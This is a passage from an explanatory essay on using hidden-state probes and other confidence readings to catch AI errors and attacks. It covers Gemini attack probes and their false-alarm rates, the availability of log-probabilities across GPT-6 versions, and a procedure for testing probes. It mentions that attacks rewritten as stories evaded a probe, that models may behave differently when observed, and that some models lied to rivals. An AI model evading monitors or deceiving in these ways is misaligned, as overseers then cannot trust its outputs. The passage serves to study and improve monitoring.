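A linear probe that averages its score over hundreds of thousands of tokens loses the signal from a request of a few dozen tokens. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this didn't solve the problem. The chosen probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Its performance on changes other than input length was mixed, and it missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story.

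False alarms matter even more here than in the hospital because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The chosen probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts, so out of a million prompts it would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 harmless prompts. Only 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the cutoffs.

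They also tested a system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A hospital could use the same design to catch factual errors by sending uncertain answers to a slower check against a drug database.

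On the overall weighted measure, Flash scored slightly better by reading the text than the chosen probe did by reading hidden states (2.04% against 2.64%, where lower is better). But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, since the model computes the hidden states anyway. This is a good reason to use a probe even when it provides no information beyond what an outside reader can get from the text.

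### Who can take the readings

Google can train such probes because it has Gemini's weights. Outside evaluators can't read a commercial model's hidden states without the developer's cooperation, and their access to token probabilities depends on the model and its settings.

Customers have limited access to confidence readings from OpenAI's newer models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities or custom values for temperature and top-p. Customers can still sample several answers and compute their semantic entropy, but they can't set the temperature, which partly determines the result.

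For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and OpenAI also lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra. Any available probabilities therefore come from a model running without reasoning, and calibration measured that way may not hold for the answers users get with reasoning on.

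Access can also change between versions without a clear announcement. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned alternatives to that token, but asking GPT-5.2 or 5.4 for two or more alternatives caused a server error. A later test succeeded with GPT-5.4 but failed with its smaller version. These tests were informal, but missing alternatives matter because the logit-margin comparison requires the scores of both YES and NO.

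OpenAI has since announced newer models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so evaluators need to check the documentation for the exact version they use. The same applies to other companies' models. If neither probabilities nor hidden states are available, an evaluator can follow Obeso and colleagues and run the finished text through an open model with a probe. This measures how the open model processes the answer, not what happened inside the commercial model that wrote it.

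### Whether readings need grounding in behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that readings of a model's internals are too fragile by themselves to support explanations based on what the model believes or doubts. On their view, even an evaluator with full access and a probe that predicts errors well needs more evidence to conclude that the probe works because the model believes its right answers and doubts its wrong ones. They want researchers to start from what a model does in many different contexts.

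One argument relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and plan her case accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Either kind of state could guide a model's answers and let a probe separate true statements from false ones. To tell which kind a model has, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model's behavior changes.

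Friedman and Duede base their positive proposal on a 2017 argument in neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish use electric fields to locate objects in the dark. Researchers studied their responses with signals that covered the whole fish, but observations of the fish hunting showed that prey produce much more local signals. Knowing this natural behavior, the researchers applied local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

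Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's natural environment. They suggest varying the model's training and system instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation it can see. The tests should also be severe, meaning that a model without the ability would almost certainly fail them.

An evaluator who only wants to rank answers by risk doesn't need to decide between belief and acceptance. Her probe is already grounded in behavior, because its labels record whether the model's answers were right. But those labels come from a limited set of contexts. The Gemini probes worked on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, so Friedman and Duede's demand for varied contexts applies to a simple ranking too.

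The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that behavior can be as ambiguous as a probe score, and that internal evidence sometimes removes the ambiguity. They quote Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that we have less behavioral evidence about language models than about people but "perfect internal access" to them. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Further behavioral tests could then keep producing the same misleading result, while a probe of its hidden states might detect the difference. In the game with allies and rivals, for instance, a suitable probe recovered the true bit from models that always gave rivals a false answer.

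"Perfect" access is an exaggeration, though, because researchers can read every number in an open model but still need labels and interventions to find out what the numbers mean. So the reply shows that internals can add evidence that behavior doesn't provide, but not that they can replace behavioral tests. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internals is worth pursuing and deny only that it is the largest part of the answer.

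Behavioral signals need the same scrutiny. Friedman and Duede cite, as one example, a finding by Sui and colleagues that hallucinated outputs read more like stories than other outputs do. They suggest taking extra care with unusually story-like text. This warning sign is easy to use, but a true account of a patient's illness can also read like a story, and a false drug warning can be as dry as a correct one. An average difference between two groups of texts is far from a severe test. The sign's usefulness would depend, as a probe's does, on how often it raises false alarms and how often the model makes errors.

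### A procedure for testing and reporting

An evaluator who plans to rely on a confidence reading can cover the main risks in five steps.

1. State the target variable. Record exactly what the labels mean and who assigned them. "Two pharmacists judged the answer wrong" and "a web search didn't confirm the name" are different targets, and a probe trained on one may do badly on the other.
2. Compare the probe with output-only and text-only baselines on the same held-out questions. The output-only baselines should include the answer's probability, where available, and agreement among repeated samples. For a text-only baseline, use a classifier or second model that reads the question and answer. If the probe does no better, it may still be worth using because it is cheap, but the result is no evidence of special information inside the model.
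3. Test it on conflict cases, where the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one, and on subjects, wordings and lengths that differ from the training data. Report these results separately, since a good overall average can hide a complete failure on a small group.
4. Recheck it after every model update. A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one version of a model, and a new version may also have a different error rate. Include a random sample of unflagged answers, or errors that the probe misses will never show up. If 1.2% of these are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain only about one error, so the sample has to be much larger to give a useful estimate.
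5. Keep external verification for claims that matter. Even a well-tested score doesn't check a drug interaction against the pharmacology. If a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient, a pharmacist should look it up whether or not the probe flagged it, and the hospital needs someone who can defend the warning it passes on.

An evaluator might report on the hospital's probe as follows, with invented figures: "We tested a linear probe on this version of the model with 2,000 held-out questions about drug interactions. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the answer's probability and 0.86 for a classifier that read only the text. Of the answers the probe flagged, 30% were wrong, compared with 5% of all answers."

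The figures show that someone with the probe can predict errors on these questions, and that a reader of the text has most of the same ability. They don't show that the model uses the information. It would be an overclaim to write, "Our probe shows that the model knows when its drug advice is wrong, so doctors can trust any answer that it doesn't flag." If the probe catches 80% of the errors, 20 of the 100 wrong answers in the test would have reached doctors without a flag.
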